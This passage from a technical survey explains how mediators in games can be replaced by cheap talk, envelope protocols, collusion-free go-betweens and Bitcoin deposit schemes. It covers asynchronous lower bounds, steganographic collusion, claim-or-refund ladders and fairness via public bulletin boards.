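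| n > 2k + 3t | Epsilon | Wills, known payoffs, punishment that works against 2k + 2t players | 3 | 6 |

With fixed rounds, an exact implementation for k = t = 1 requires seven players, or six with a punishment. Delays therefore raise the requirement by two players in each case, unless the group accepts a small error. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* shows that the first threshold also suffices for sequential equilibria when no players are faulty.

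Secret sharing shows why an exact implementation needs the extra players. Suppose one of four players may cheat, and player 2 shares a secret as points on a line but never sends player 4 a share. The others cannot wait for player 4 to confirm receipt, because player 4 might be the faulty player, so they accept the sharing. If player 2 later reports a false share, the players have only three shares to compare and cannot tell which is false. With a fifth player, at least four would hold shares, and the three true ones would identify the secret.

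In general, the group needs more than 3(k + t) shares to correct k + t false ones, but it can count on only n − k − t players having received a share, so n must be greater than 4(k + t). *Revisiting Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Computation with Optimal Resilience* (Abraham, Dolev and Stern, 2020) proves that with n ≤ 4t, every protocol for verifiable secret sharing has some chance of never ending. According to *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems* (2019), the players can make that chance as small as they like if n > 3t.

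*An Almost-Surely Terminating Polynomial Protocol for Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) gives an efficient protocol for agreement alone that needs only n > 3t and ends with probability 1.

For the second threshold, the designer only needs to know a bound M on the difference between payoffs. If the protocol goes wrong with probability δ, a deviator gains at most about 2δM. The rule for players who never act hardly matters here because players rarely get stuck, and it doesn't matter for the first threshold because the probability of getting stuck is zero.

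### A punishment that breaks the deadlock

The last two thresholds rely on wills. If the conversation stalls, the honest players' wills carry out the punishment, so a self-interested player has a reason to keep sending messages. The threat works only if the honest players either all finish normally or all punish.

With eight players and k = t = 1, the group can ensure this by adding a last step, in which each player who has completed the computation broadcasts "OK" and finishes only after receiving seven OKs. Eight players can simulate a broadcast channel for this purpose even if two of them cheat.

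- If one player goes silent, the other seven still send their OKs and finish. A single faulty player therefore cannot trigger the punishment.
- If two players go silent, there are at most six OKs. Nobody finishes, and all six wills carry out the punishment.
- If any honest player finishes, at least five of the seven OKs came from honest players. The underlying protocol guarantees that once five honest players have completed the computation, the sixth will too, so all six finish.

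For other values of k and t, a player waits for 3(k + t) + 1 OKs. These must arrive even if t players are silent, so n − t must be at least 3(k + t) + 1, which gives n > 3k + 4t.

With six players, the guarantee is weaker and allows a small error. If two players deviate, two of the four honest players may finish before the other two get stuck, leaving only those two to carry out the punishment. Any two players must therefore be able to punish the other four.

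A punishment can also fail if players learn too much before the end. Suppose seven players, two of whom may collude, can each play 0, play 1 or pass. If at least three pass, everyone gets 1.1. Otherwise, everyone gets 1 if all those who don't pass play 0, 2 if they all play 1, and nothing if some play 0 and others play 1. A mediator tosses a fair coin to choose 0 or 1 and tells everyone to play it, which gives each player 1.5 on average. Passing looks like a suitable punishment because it gives everyone only 1.1.

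But suppose the mediator first picks another random bit a and sends each player i the value of a + bi modulo 2. Player 1 receives a + b and player 2 receives a, so together they can work out b. If the players replace this mediator with cheap talk, players 1 and 2 can stall whenever b is 0 and get 1.1 instead of 1, which raises their average payoff to 1.55. The paper's remedy is to rewrite the mediator's plan so that players learn nothing about the outcome until they receive their final recommendations.

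The OKs may create a similar opportunity, because in the paper's outline players send them after computing their results. Players 1 and 2 could apparently see a recommendation of 0 and then withhold their OKs. The group could prevent this by collecting the OKs before anyone recovers a recommendation, since the five honest players can recover the recommendations without the other two.

### Why exact implementation needs more than 4(k + t) players

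In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, Geffner and Halpern (2023) proved that the first threshold is the best possible. For any smaller group with more than k + t + 1 players, some equilibrium with a mediator has no exact implementation.

Their main argument concerns four players, one of whom may be malicious. Each holds a bit, and they want to know whether at least as many of them hold a 1 as a 0. The scheduler delays player 4. The other three have to finish without it, because player 4 might be the malicious one. Consider three runs in which everyone is honest:

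| Run | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 (delayed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer is 1 in all three runs, with or without player 4's bit. Player 1 holds a 1 in both A and B and must not learn which of the others holds the 0. So for every conversation in run A, there must be a possible conversation in run B in which player 1 sees exactly the same messages. Similarly, player 2 must not be able to tell B from C. Players 1 and 2 can therefore have the same conversation with each other in all three runs.

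Now suppose that all four bits are 0 and that player 3 is malicious. It sends player 1 the messages from run C and player 2 the messages from run A. Player 1 holds a 0 in run C and player 2 holds a 0 in run A, so their bits match those runs. If their coin tosses also match, neither notices anything unusual and both output 1. With a trusted party, the answer would be 0, because player 3 could add only one 1 by lying.

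The coin tosses may match very rarely, but they do so with nonzero probability, so no protocol can compute this function with perfect security. For larger k and t, the same argument applies with groups of up to k + t players in place of the four individuals.

In an earlier proof in his thesis, Ran Canetti tried to make players 1 and 2 output different answers. Geffner and Halpern point out that the players could prevent this by running an agreement protocol at the end, and Canetti accepted that the proof had a problem. Geffner and Halpern's argument avoids this problem because both players output the same wrong answer.

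Geffner and Halpern turn this into a result about mediators by designing a game that rewards players for breaking the security of the computation. Self-interested deviators gain if they make the honest players output an answer that a trusted party could not have given. They can also bet on what everyone's inputs are. Let p be the probability that someone who knows only the answer and the deviators' own inputs guesses correctly. A correct guess earns 1/p − 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the average payoff is zero unless the conversation has leaked information. If p is 1/4, for example, a correct guess earns 3, and a leak that raised the chance of guessing correctly to 1/2 would raise the average payoff to 1.

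In this game, any cheap-talk equilibrium that implements the mediator's plan must also compute the function securely against coalitions of exactly k + t players. Geffner and Halpern show that such a computation is impossible when 3(k + t) ≤ n ≤ 4(k + t). For smaller n, their proof uses weak Byzantine agreement instead. Their definition of implementation requires only what the 2019 paper calls weak implementation, so the result rules out weak implementation too.

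The second threshold, n > 3(k + t), is also the best possible, because smaller groups sometimes fail even with fixed rounds. The 2021 preprint *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* still left open whether n > 3k + 4t is necessary when the players have a punishment. The 2019 paper also left open how much cryptography would help.

### Networks with a limit on delays

Blockchains usually assume partial synchrony, which Halpern describes as an upper limit on how long messages take to arrive. If the players know this limit, they can make each round that long, treat any later message as missing, and use protocols designed for fixed rounds, although every round then takes as long as the slowest possible message. If the limit is too low, honest players whose messages arrive late count towards the t faulty ones.

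Halpern points out that even this setting differs from one with fixed rounds, because a player can delay acting until it hears from someone else. In Chicken, a player advised to play C would like to wait for evidence of the other player's move before deciding whether to dare.

If a limit exists but the players don't know it, Geffner and Halpern's impossibility proof appears to apply. The scheduler in the proof delays player 4 only until each of the others has had a certain number of turns, and an unknown limit could be longer than that. The protocol for n > 4(k + t) players remains an equilibrium whether or not the players know the limit, because it has to withstand every scheduler, including those that deliver messages within the limit.

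## Side conversations and unwanted equilibria

A mediator who speaks to each player separately keeps the players from speaking to one another. Cheap talk lets them do so, because they can send other messages over the channels the protocol uses. Colluding players can use this extra communication to pool what they know, and it can also create unwanted equilibria.

### One message that undoes an equilibrium

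The guessing game described earlier has four players in the full version by Abraham and colleagues. Players 3 and 4 can each pass for a payoff of 1, or guess player 1's secret bit for a payoff of 5 if they are right and −5 if they are wrong. Player 2 also holds a random bit. Players 1 and 2 make no guesses, and each gets player 3's payoff if player 2's bit is 0 and player 4's payoff if it is 1.

If everyone passes, everyone gets 1, and a coalition that cannot communicate has no reason to deviate. But suppose player 1 sends its bit to player 3, who plays it and gets 5. Players 1 and 2 then get 5 if player 2's bit is 0, and 1 otherwise, because player 4 still passes. Their average payoff is 3, although the paper gives 2.5. Players 1 and 3 could carry out this plan without player 2's help.

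A mediator could sustain the equilibrium by preventing the players from talking to each other, but no cheap-talk protocol can, because player 1 can always send that message. The thresholds that Abraham and colleagues give for replacing a mediator therefore apply only to equilibria that remain equilibria when the players can talk to each other.

In a variant of the game, players 1 and 2 get −5 if player 3 guesses when player 2's bit is 1. If player 1 reveals its bit, player 3 guesses every time, and players 1 and 2 average 0. With two rounds of talk, all three players can average 3. Player 2 first tells player 1 its bit, and player 1 then reveals its own bit to player 3 only if player 2's is 0. Abraham and colleagues state that one round is not enough here, but players 1 and 2 could both send their bits to player 3 in the same round. That plan fails only if player 3 would break a promise to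 pass when player 2's bit is 1.

### More equilibria than anyone asked for

Even without collusion, the players may end up in the wrong equilibrium. In Chicken, both players doing the opposite of what the mediator recommends is an equilibrium. The result is the bad draw described earlier, in which (D,D) replaces (C,C), and each player averages 2 instead of 3 1/3.

Talk can add equilibria that are worse than any in the game with the mediator. Suppose the mediator only tosses a public coin. After each toss, the players must play a Nash equilibrium of Chicken, so their expected payoffs add up to at least 5. If they talk through Kim and Lee instead, they can use Bárány's protocol to carry out the bad draw, and their expected payoffs then add up to only 4.

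An extra equilibrium can also benefit the players but harm someone else. Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski, in *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design*, describe a game in which player 1 knows which of two equally likely states holds and player 2 does not. In one state both get 2 if they choose U and L, and in the other both get 1 if they choose D and R. Otherwise both get 0. If the players can send messages only to the mediator, player 2 has to choose without knowing the state and gets at most 1 on average. If player 1 can send player 2 a single bit, they can both average 1.5. Someone who designs an auction to produce a certain result does not want bidders to find new equilibria this way.

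The constructions so far offer only partial implementation, meaning that the cheap-talk game has an equilibrium with the desired outcome but may also have other equilibria. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to have the desired outcome. Plain talk cannot achieve this for the mediator's plan in Chicken, because it is always an equilibrium for the players to ignore everything they hear and play (C,D).

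Kar, Ray and Serrano (2005), in *Multiple Equilibria as a Difficulty in Understanding Correlated Distributions*, proved that the difficulty remains even for mechanisms that can impose an outcome. They consider a designer who wants one mechanism for Chicken that works whatever the exact payoffs are. Their proof uses Eric Maskin's condition that a mechanism with only one equilibrium outcome must keep producing that outcome if the payoffs change without making any alternative newly attractive. The outcome is still an equilibrium after such a change because no player can switch to something it prefers.

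Chicken violates this condition. Suppose that a player who plays D against C gets 4.5 and the other gets 0.5. If both play C, each gets 3.5, and if both play D, each gets 0. The best symmetric plan then gives (C,C) a probability of 1/5 and (D,C) and (C,D) 2/5 each. Now add 0.5 to every payoff except those for (D,D), which restores the usual game. The plan never leads to (D,D), so it gains the full 0.5, and no alternative can gain more. The plan therefore remains an equilibrium outcome of the mechanism. But in the usual game the designer wants each of these three pairs to have a probability of 1/3, so the mechanism has an unwanted equilibrium in which each player gets 3.2 instead of 3 1/3.

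The proof covers every rule that picks a correlated equilibrium giving positive probability to each of these three pairs and zero to (D,D). It depends on using the same mechanism for many different payoffs. Kar and colleagues suggest that designers could instead implement the whole set of correlated equilibria, as the universal schemes of Bárány and Forges do, or accept a distribution arbitrarily close to the one they want. They also leave open whether a mechanism could succeed if it had to rule out only unwanted subgame-perfect equilibria.

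### Envelopes and a ballot box

Izmalkov and colleagues instead aim to keep every equilibrium of the game with the mediator and add none. Their players sit around a table with identical envelopes and a ballot box that shuffles them. Once the players have committed to their reports, each has only one permitted action at every turn, so they can't send hidden messages through their choice of action. A player who does anything else pays a large fine and triggers a fixed outcome, just as if they had refused to report to the mediator. Nobody learns anything new until the end, when all the players swap envelopes at once. The players therefore have the same real choices as they would with the mediator.

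In a later version, described in *Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010), the players hand over their envelopes at the start and then do nothing. A helper performs every operation in full view and never sees private information. Each small envelope holds a number from 1 to 5, and a row of five envelopes encodes one bit. In the 2005 paper, the order 12345 stands for 0 and 12453 stands for 1.

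One basic operation computes the inverse of a hidden order, which lists where each number stands. In 23145, the number 1 is third, 2 is first and 3 is second, so the inverse is 31245. The helper can produce it without learning either order:

1. The helper publicly fills five new envelopes with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and puts one beside each of the original five.
2. It seals each pair in a larger envelope.
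3. The ballot box shuffles the larger envelopes.
4. The helper opens the larger envelopes, then opens only the original envelope in each pair. Suppose these show 1, 5, 2, 4 and 3.
5. It rearranges the pairs so that the open numbers read 12345. The new envelopes, still sealed, now contain the inverse.

| | Original envelopes | New envelopes |
|---|---|---|
| **Paired** | 2 3 1 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| **After the shuffle** | 1 5 2 4 3 | 3 5 1 4 2 |
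| **After rearranging** | 1 2 3 4 5 | 3 1 2 4 5 |

The onlookers see only the row 15243. The shuffle makes all 120 possible rows equally likely whatever the original order was, so they learn nothing about that order.

Similar operations copy an order or apply one order after another, and together they can compute any rule. For example, to check whether two bits are both 1, the helper re-encodes the second bit so that it matters which order is applied first, then applies both orders and undoes both. If either bit is 0, the operations cancel and leave 12345. If both are 1, they leave a different order. Each logical step takes a fixed number of operations, whereas a simple table with one envelope for every pair of 150-bit reports would need 2³⁰⁰ envelopes.

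These two papers cover mediators that publicly announce an outcome. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2008) used a variant of the ballot box to extend the approach to correlated equilibrium. An exact match also preserves any bad equilibria in the mediator's game, such as the one in which both players in Chicken do the opposite of what the mediator tells them. The players must also meet in person to make sure nobody opens an envelope early, and trust the shuffling machine. Abraham and colleagues note that players cannot build such envelopes and ballot boxes from standard computer systems and cryptography.

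### Leaving no room for hidden messages

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) requires envelopes only before the game begins. It defines a protocol as collusion-free if cheaters can coordinate no better than if each sat in a sealed room and could communicate only with a trusted dealer. The definition still allows them to plan beforehand and compare notes afterwards.

The main obstacle is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Secure protocols need random choices, and any random choice can carry a signal. A poker player with an ace could encrypt a message repeatedly until the ciphertext starts with a 1. An accomplice would know that the 1 means an ace, while everyone else would see an ordinary ciphertext.

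Lepinski and colleagues therefore have the players make all their random choices before the deal. The players can hide messages at this stage, but they have no cards to reveal yet. After the deal, they communicate only by public announcement, and each move has exactly one valid message. Each player proves that its message is the valid one with a zero-knowledge proof that also has only one acceptable form. The honest players stop the game if a proof fails.

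A three-card game shows why public announcements alone are not enough. A dealer privately shows player 1 all three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Players 1, 2 and 3 then publicly guess the colours of cards 1, 2 and 3 in turn. If player 1 always guesses right, its guess reveals nothing about card 2, so player 2 is right only half the time.

If a protocol with only public announcements replaces the dealer, players 1 and 2 can agree in advance on every key and random number they will use. Player 2 can then decode everything that player 1 can, and both always guess right. Envelopes prevent this by making each player's keys depend on random numbers from the others. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone opens one, so that players cannot use their own envelopes to pass on what they have just read.

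The method works for finite games in which all actions are public. Standard poker qualifies, but a variant in which players reveal only how many cards they are exchanging does not, because the message that conceals a player's choice can carry a signal. In a game with no maximum length, accomplices could use their moves to tell each other what they found in their envelopes. The method also cannot stop players from winking, coughing or timing their messages.

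### A go-between that keeps players apart

Players in different cities cannot watch one another's envelopes. In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues instead have players send every message through a go-between. The go-between and the sender jointly compute the sender's next message in an ordinary secure protocol. The go-between then sends the other players fresh commitments to that message, using randomness it chooses itself, which removes any hidden signal. A player who quits can reveal only that somebody quit, not who or when.

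The go-between is a mediator with a more limited role, and it does not learn the players' private inputs. If it is dishonest, it can help cheating players communicate, but the protocol still provides the usual security for the computation. That security requires a PKI or an honest set-up phase. Without one, a dishonest go-between could split the players into groups that unknowingly run separate computations.

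Maccabi, an Israeli health fund, physically isolated the bidders in an auction among insurance companies. After a search for phones, the bidders sat in separate rooms, and an auctioneer went from room to room to collect bids. Alwen and colleagues suggest that a server could have replaced the auctioneer.

Isolation is harder to guarantee when players have another way to communicate, even a limited one. Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (2012), show that a collusion-free protocol can then increase how much the players can communicate. Suppose the go-between accepts a 256-bit message from player 1, returns a random 128-bit password, and gives the message to player 2 if player 2 presents that password. This is harmless if the players have no other contact, because player 2 has almost no chance of guessing the password. But if player 1 can send the password by another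 route, player 2 can use those 128 bits to get the 256-bit message.

A collusion-preserving protocol prevents this amplification. It lets players communicate no more than they could with a trusted party and the same outside channels, whatever those channels are. This matters when players run several protocols at once, since each could serve as an outside channel for the others. Even knowing which step a protocol has reached could help players collude, so the go-between in the 2012 paper hides the protocol's progress until it delivers the results.

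Alwen and colleagues proved that any communication system that can support such protocols for every task must isolate the players as effectively as the trusted party would, supply its own randomness, and be programmable for the task. Ordinary digital networks fail to isolate the players. Two players with a private line can send each other anything, and on a broadcast channel a player can announce its cards. The honest players may stop the game when they hear this, but by then the accomplice knows the cards. Lu (2022) points out in *Security and Privacy of Incentive-Driven Mechanisms* that cheaters can always collude in this way if nothing filters their messages.

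No protocol can stop players from colluding by telephone. Preventing hidden messages is more useful when the protocol is the players' only contact, for example when a large network selects strangers at random to run a computation. *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) replaces the go-between with a broadcast channel and trusted hardware tokens. Its protocol is collusion-preserving as long as nobody aborts, and it identifies and penalises anyone who does, so that players have no incentive to abort.

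## Public ledgers, deposits and financial penalties

In many of the protocols described so far, players can punish someone who quits only through their actions in the underlying game, and some games offer no suitable punishment. If players deposit money before they start, a quitter can lose the deposit instead. A bank or escrow agent could hold the deposits, but it would be another trusted party. A public ledger such as Bitcoin's can replace the bank or agent. It is a list of payments that many computers maintain together and anyone can read, and it lets payers attach conditions to a payment.

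*Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) shows how to build a timed commitment from Bitcoin transactions. A player commits to a secret and locks a deposit. It gets the deposit back if it reveals the secret before a deadline, and otherwise pays a fine. In the coin toss described earlier, Row may refuse to open its commitment because it has lost. With a timed commitment, refusing costs Row money even if the game offers no way to punish it. Andrychowicz and colleagues used timed commitments to run lotteries without a gambling site, and carried out the transactions on the real Bitcoin network.

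Bentov and Kumaresan (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, base everything on a single building block, the claim-or-refund transaction:

1. The sender locks an amount of money and names a receiver, a condition and a deadline.
2. The receiver can claim the money before the deadline by publishing data that meet the condition. Everyone can read these data.
3. If the receiver has not claimed the money by the deadline, it goes back to the sender.

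This takes only two Bitcoin transactions. Silence returns the money to the player who locked it, which is the opposite of its effect in a timed commitment.

### Why the order of deposits matters

In a computation with penalties, the players first run an ordinary secure computation, which need not be fair. It splits the result into random pieces, one per player, and gives everyone commitments to all the pieces, so that nobody can later pass off a false one. A player who quits at this stage has learned nothing about the result. The players then need the ledger to exchange their pieces.

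A simple exchange of deposits can cost an honest party money. Suppose Row and Column each hold a piece of the result, and the fine for quitting is one coin. Row locks a coin that Column can claim by publishing Column's piece. Column is then supposed to lock a coin that Row can claim by publishing Row's piece, but it can instead claim Row's coin without making a deposit. Row then learns the result but has lost a coin.

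Bentov and Kumaresan prevent this by making Row's coin harder to claim:

1. Row locks a coin that Column can claim by publishing both pieces before a late deadline.
2. Column locks a coin that Row can claim by publishing Row's piece before an earlier deadline.
3. Row publishes its piece and takes Column's coin.
4. Column now has both pieces. It publishes them and takes Row's coin.

At the end, both players know the result and neither has gained or lost money. Column cannot claim Row's coin without Row's piece, which Row publishes only after Column has deposited its own coin. If Column stops after step 3, it knows the result and Row does not, but Row keeps Column's coin. The gap between the deadlines gives Column time to claim Row's coin even if Row publishes at the last moment.

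Anyone who reads the ledger can put the pieces together, which would ruin a plan that depends on private recommendations. The players can keep the recommendations private by masking them. In Chicken, let 0 stand for C and 1 for D. Each player enters a secret random bit into the computation, which adds it to that player's recommendation modulo 2. If the recommendations are C for Row and D for Column and both secret bits are 1, the ledger shows 1 for Row and 0 for Column. Row adds its own bit to the 1 modulo 2 and gets 0, which is C. Nobody else knows Row's bit, so nobody else can tell from the 1 which action was recommended to Row.

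### A ladder for larger groups

A simple chain of deposits fails with three players. Suppose player 3 pays player 1 a coin for publishing piece 1, player 2 pays player 3 a coin for publishing pieces 1 and 3, and player 1 pays player 2 a coin for publishing all three. If players 1 and 2 collude, they have every piece once player 3 has published piece 3, and player 2 can then withhold piece 2. Player 3 doesn't get the result, and it has no compensation because it has paid one coin and received one.

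Bentov and Kumaresan use larger deposits for the players who learn more. Players 1 and 2 each lock one coin that player 3 can claim with all three pieces. Player 3 then locks two coins that player 2 can claim with pieces 1 and 2. Finally, player 2 locks one coin that player 1 can claim with piece 1. The players claim these deposits in reverse order. The table shows each player's net gain or loss after each claim, counting unclaimed deposits as returned.

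| Latest claim | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Who can recover the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 publishes piece 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | Players 2 and 3, if they collude |
| Player 2 publishes piece 2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | Player 3 |
| Player 3 publishes piece 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Everyone |

If player 3 stops after the second claim, it alone knows the result, and the other two each have a coin. If players 2 and 3 collude and stop after the first claim, player 1 has a coin. Whenever a coalition learns the result and withholds it, each player outside the coalition ends up at least one coin ahead.

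With n players, players 1 to n − 1 each lock one coin for player n. Each player s + 1 also locks s coins for player s, starting with player n and working down. The largest deposit is n − 1 coins, and the total is (n − 1)(n + 2)/2, or 5 coins for three players, 54 for ten and 5,049 for a hundred. The deposits and claims have to happen one after another, in about 2n steps. Bitcoin takes about an hour to add six blocks of transactions. If players wait that long for each step to be securely on the ledger, a group of ten needs about 20 hours.

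### How large a deposit must be

Let g be what a player gains by quitting, d the deposit, and q the probability that the others detect the quitting and the player loses the deposit. Quitting does not pay if

qd > g.

In Chicken, a column player who learns its recommendation first and hears C can gain 5/6 by quitting, if the row player responds by mixing its actions as the mediator would. Suppose one unit of payoff is worth $1,200, so the gain g is $1,000. If detection is certain, any deposit above $1,000 is enough. If the probability of detection q is 80%, the deposit must exceed $1,250, and if q is 50%, it must exceed $2,000.

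In the two-player protocol, q is close to 1 because everyone can see on the ledger that Column has not made its claim. It may be much lower for cheating off the ledger, such as sending a false message during the computation, because an honest player may know who cheated but be unable to convince anyone else. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) gives a protocol that lets everyone identify a malicious party. *Insured MPC* (Baum, David and Dowsley, 2020) produces either the result or a publicly verifiable proof of who misbehaved, which a program on the ledger can use to fine them.

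Honest players may also lose their deposits by accident, for instance if their connection fails just before a deadline. If this happens with probability r, honest play costs rd on average and the condition becomes (q − r)d > g. With q at 80% and r at 5%, the deposit in the example must exceed $1,333, and an honest player loses about $67 per run on average. Later deadlines make such accidents rarer but keep the money locked up longer.

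Locking up capital costs every player money, even if nobody cheats. At a 10% annual cost of capital, locking up $1,250 for a day costs 34 cents. This is trivial compared with the gain from the mediator's plan, which gives each player 1/3 more than a public coin toss, or $400 here. But if a company could gain $10 million by quitting, a deposit of $12.5 million locked up for 30 days would cost it about $103,000.

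Deposits can also replace the fake rounds described earlier. In the game where three players try to match a secret bit, a player who is right while another is wrong gets u. In a round that everyone knows to be real, withholding a piece gives an average of (1 + u)/2 and announcing it gives 1, so a player gains (u − 1)/2 by withholding. When u is 5, no protocol with fake rounds works, but a deposit worth more than 2 makes a single real round safe if the players are sure to detect withholding. This is consistent with the theorem that such protocols cannot have a fixed maximum length, because that theorem is about talk that does not affect payoffs.

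As with fake rounds, however, the players must know roughly how much the others could gain. Choudhuri, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in an Unfair World*, object that this is often unrealistic. A party may so value being the only one to know the result that no practical deposit would deter it, and some results are impossible to price. They also describe a bidder who learns that she has lost an auction, blames a network failure, and tries again with a bid just above the winning one. Her gain depends on the value of the item, which may be unrelated to the ledger.

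### Compensation costs more than deterrence

The ladder's deposits grow with the group because the ladder pays every player who did not get the result. One quitter can leave n − 1 others uninformed, so each potential quitter must have at least n − 1 coins at stake. If the aim is only to deter quitting, a single deposit of more than g/q is enough for a group of any size, and the others can share the deposit if the player forfeits it. Coalitions require larger deposits because only one member has to quit for all of them to benefit, so that member's deposit has to outweigh the whole coalition's gains.

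A fine of this size meets the standard of strong secure equilibrium, which Brice's doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–25) recommends for protocols among agents who do not trust one another. Under this standard, no coalition can harm another player without also harming at least one of its own members. This is weaker than t-immunity, which rules out the harm altogether. For example, a player whose computer crashes may forfeit its deposit, but the others still don't have their recommendations.

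Other work has reduced the cost of the penalties themselves. Kumaresan, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan made the ladder more efficient. Kumaresan and Bentov (2016), in *Amortizing Secure Computation with Penalties*, spread the cost over many computations. If locking and returning a deposit costs $10 in fees, for example, using it for 500 draws in Chicken reduces the fees to two cents per draw. *Instantaneous Decentralized Poker* also spreads the cost over many computations, lets the result determine how the players' money is divided, and needs fewer ledger transactions and smaller deposits than the earlier schemes.

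### Players who stall

In Bentov and Kumaresan's protocol, a player can waste the others' time without paying a fine. Row can lock its coin, wait for Column to do the same, and then publish nothing. Neither learns the result and both get their coins back, but Column has paid transaction fees and had its money locked up.

*Fair and Robust Multi-party Computation Using a Global Transaction Ledger* (Kiayias, Zhou and Zikas, 2016) closes this gap. Once the players have made their initial deposits, each honest player receives either the result or compensation, so blocking the computation costs money even if nobody has learned anything. The protocol takes a constant number of rounds, however large the group. If the players instead identified whoever stopped the protocol and restarted without them, each new attempt might fail because of another malicious player, so the number of rounds could grow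 with the number of such players.

They also prove that the protocol remains secure when it runs alongside others that use the same ledger. This matters because a fine deters a player only if the money is still lost after the protocol ends. The protocol's transactions were too complex for Bitcoin in 2016, so they explain how to implement it on Ethereum, a ledger that can run programs.

### Fairness without fines

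Cleve's theorem rules out fairness in general when players can only send messages and half or more may be malicious. Choudhuri and colleagues show that fairness becomes possible with a public bulletin board and a powerful form of encryption, and their method doesn't require pricing the result. The board must be permanent and must give anyone who posts on it an unforgeable proof of publication. A blockchain or Google's public logs of website certificates could serve as the board.

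They use witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone who can prove a particular statement can read it. Here, the statement is that certain codes have appeared on the board.

1. Each player picks a random secret code. An ordinary, possibly unfair, computation gives the players the encrypted result, along with the value of a one-way function for each code.
2. The players send one another their codes and use these values to check them.
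3. Any player who has all the codes can post them on the board, and uses the proof of publication to decrypt the result.

A player who quits during the first step may have the encrypted result but cannot read it, because the other players will not send their codes. A player who quits after receiving the codes must post them all to read the result. The others can then copy the codes and the proof from the board and read the result too. Posts count only within an agreed period, because otherwise a quitter could wait to post until the others had stopped watching.

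Nobody needs to know anyone's payoffs, and no money changes hands. A player can still prevent the others from learning the result by quitting early, but it then learns nothing itself. If the board fails, the players lose only fairness, since the result is still correct and their inputs remain private.

The witness encryption constructions available in 2017 were so inefficient that Choudhuri and colleagues present this version only as a proof that fairness is possible. For practical use, they replace witness encryption with trusted hardware that decrypts the result only when it receives a valid proof of publication. They tested a prototype in which two players searched a list of up to 1,000 items. The encryption needed for fairness added less than a second to the main phase of the computation, even with six players.

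The prototype used Bitcoin as its board and accepted six consecutive blocks as proof of publication. Waiting for six blocks takes far longer than the computation, but players can skip the board if they all cooperate by exchanging the keys to a second encrypted copy of the result. They use the board only if someone fails to send their key. A proof based on blocks is also weaker than a digital signature. With enough computing power and time, an attacker could produce the blocks in secret and decrypt the result without publishing anything. The hardware limits this risk by accepting a proof only within a short time.

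### Altered and censored transactions

A flaw in early Bitcoin could prevent deposits from being returned. Anyone could slightly alter a transaction before the network recorded it, which changed its identifier but not its effect. The transaction that was supposed to return a deposit referred to the deposit by its identifier, so it became invalid if that identifier changed. Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues tested such alterations on the live network in *On the Malleability of Bitcoin Transactions* (2015). They found that the alterations were very easy and usually succeeded, and that most popular wallet programs could not fully handle them. Their earlier paper, *Fair Two-Party Computations via Bitcoin Deposits* (2013), assumes a slightly modified Bitcoin. An upgrade in 2017 solved the problem for transactions that use a newer format.

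Censorship is harder to rule out. In the two-player protocol, Column can read Row's piece as soon as Row sends its claim to the network, before the ledger records it. Suppose Column bribes the computers that add new transactions to leave out Row's claim until the deadline has passed. Column then gets its coin back and knows the result. It can stay silent, leaving Row with neither the result nor compensation, or it can publish both pieces and take Row's coin as well.

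If Column can pay c to keep the claim off the ledger, it can quit without losing its deposit. Deterrence therefore requires c > g as well as qd > g, and a larger deposit does not help if c is too low. A later deadline raises c, since Column has to pay for more blocks, but it also raises the cost of locked capital. The bulletin-board protocol is less vulnerable to this attack, because a player who keeps the codes off the board cannot read the result either.

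### False inputs and disobedience

No deposit can deter a lie that nobody can detect. In the parity example, a player who enters the opposite of its true bit sends the same messages as an honest player whose true bit is the one entered. The probability of detection, q, is therefore zero, and no deposit d satisfies qd > g.

Inputs that consist of money are an exception. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that secure computation normally does not guarantee that inputs are genuine or that anyone respects the outcome, but a protocol on Bitcoin can link both inputs and outcomes to real transactions. In their lotteries, players can stake only coins they own, and the loser cannot refuse to pay.

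In most games, players act outside the ledger, so a deposit does not make them obey, and obeying must still be optimal without it. If the ledger records the actions, deposits can achieve more than a mediator. Suppose each player in Chicken forfeits more than 1 for daring. Daring against C then gives less than 4, so both are willing to play C, and each gets 4 instead of the 3 1/3 they get under the mediator's plan.

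*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies binding promises of this kind in games with private information. Before the Sender learns the state, the players can promise payments that depend on the state and the Receiver's action. These promises are enforceable only if someone can verify both the state and the action afterwards.

In the Sender-Receiver game where the mediator needed a coin, such a promise gives the Sender a reason to report the state truthfully without a mediator. Without either, a Sender in state B would not admit it, because the Receiver would respond with Z. Suppose the Receiver promises to pay the Sender 1.5 if the state turns out to be B and the Receiver has chosen Z. In state B, Z is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to the Receiver, while Y is worth 2. The Sender can therefore report B and expect Y, which gives it 2 instead of the 1 it would get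 by lying. In state A, it tells the truth and gets 2 from X.

| | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No useful communication | 1 | 2 |
| With the mediator | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| With the Receiver's promise | 2 | 2.5 |

The Receiver never has to pay, because it never chooses Z. No mediator could achieve this outcome without the promise.

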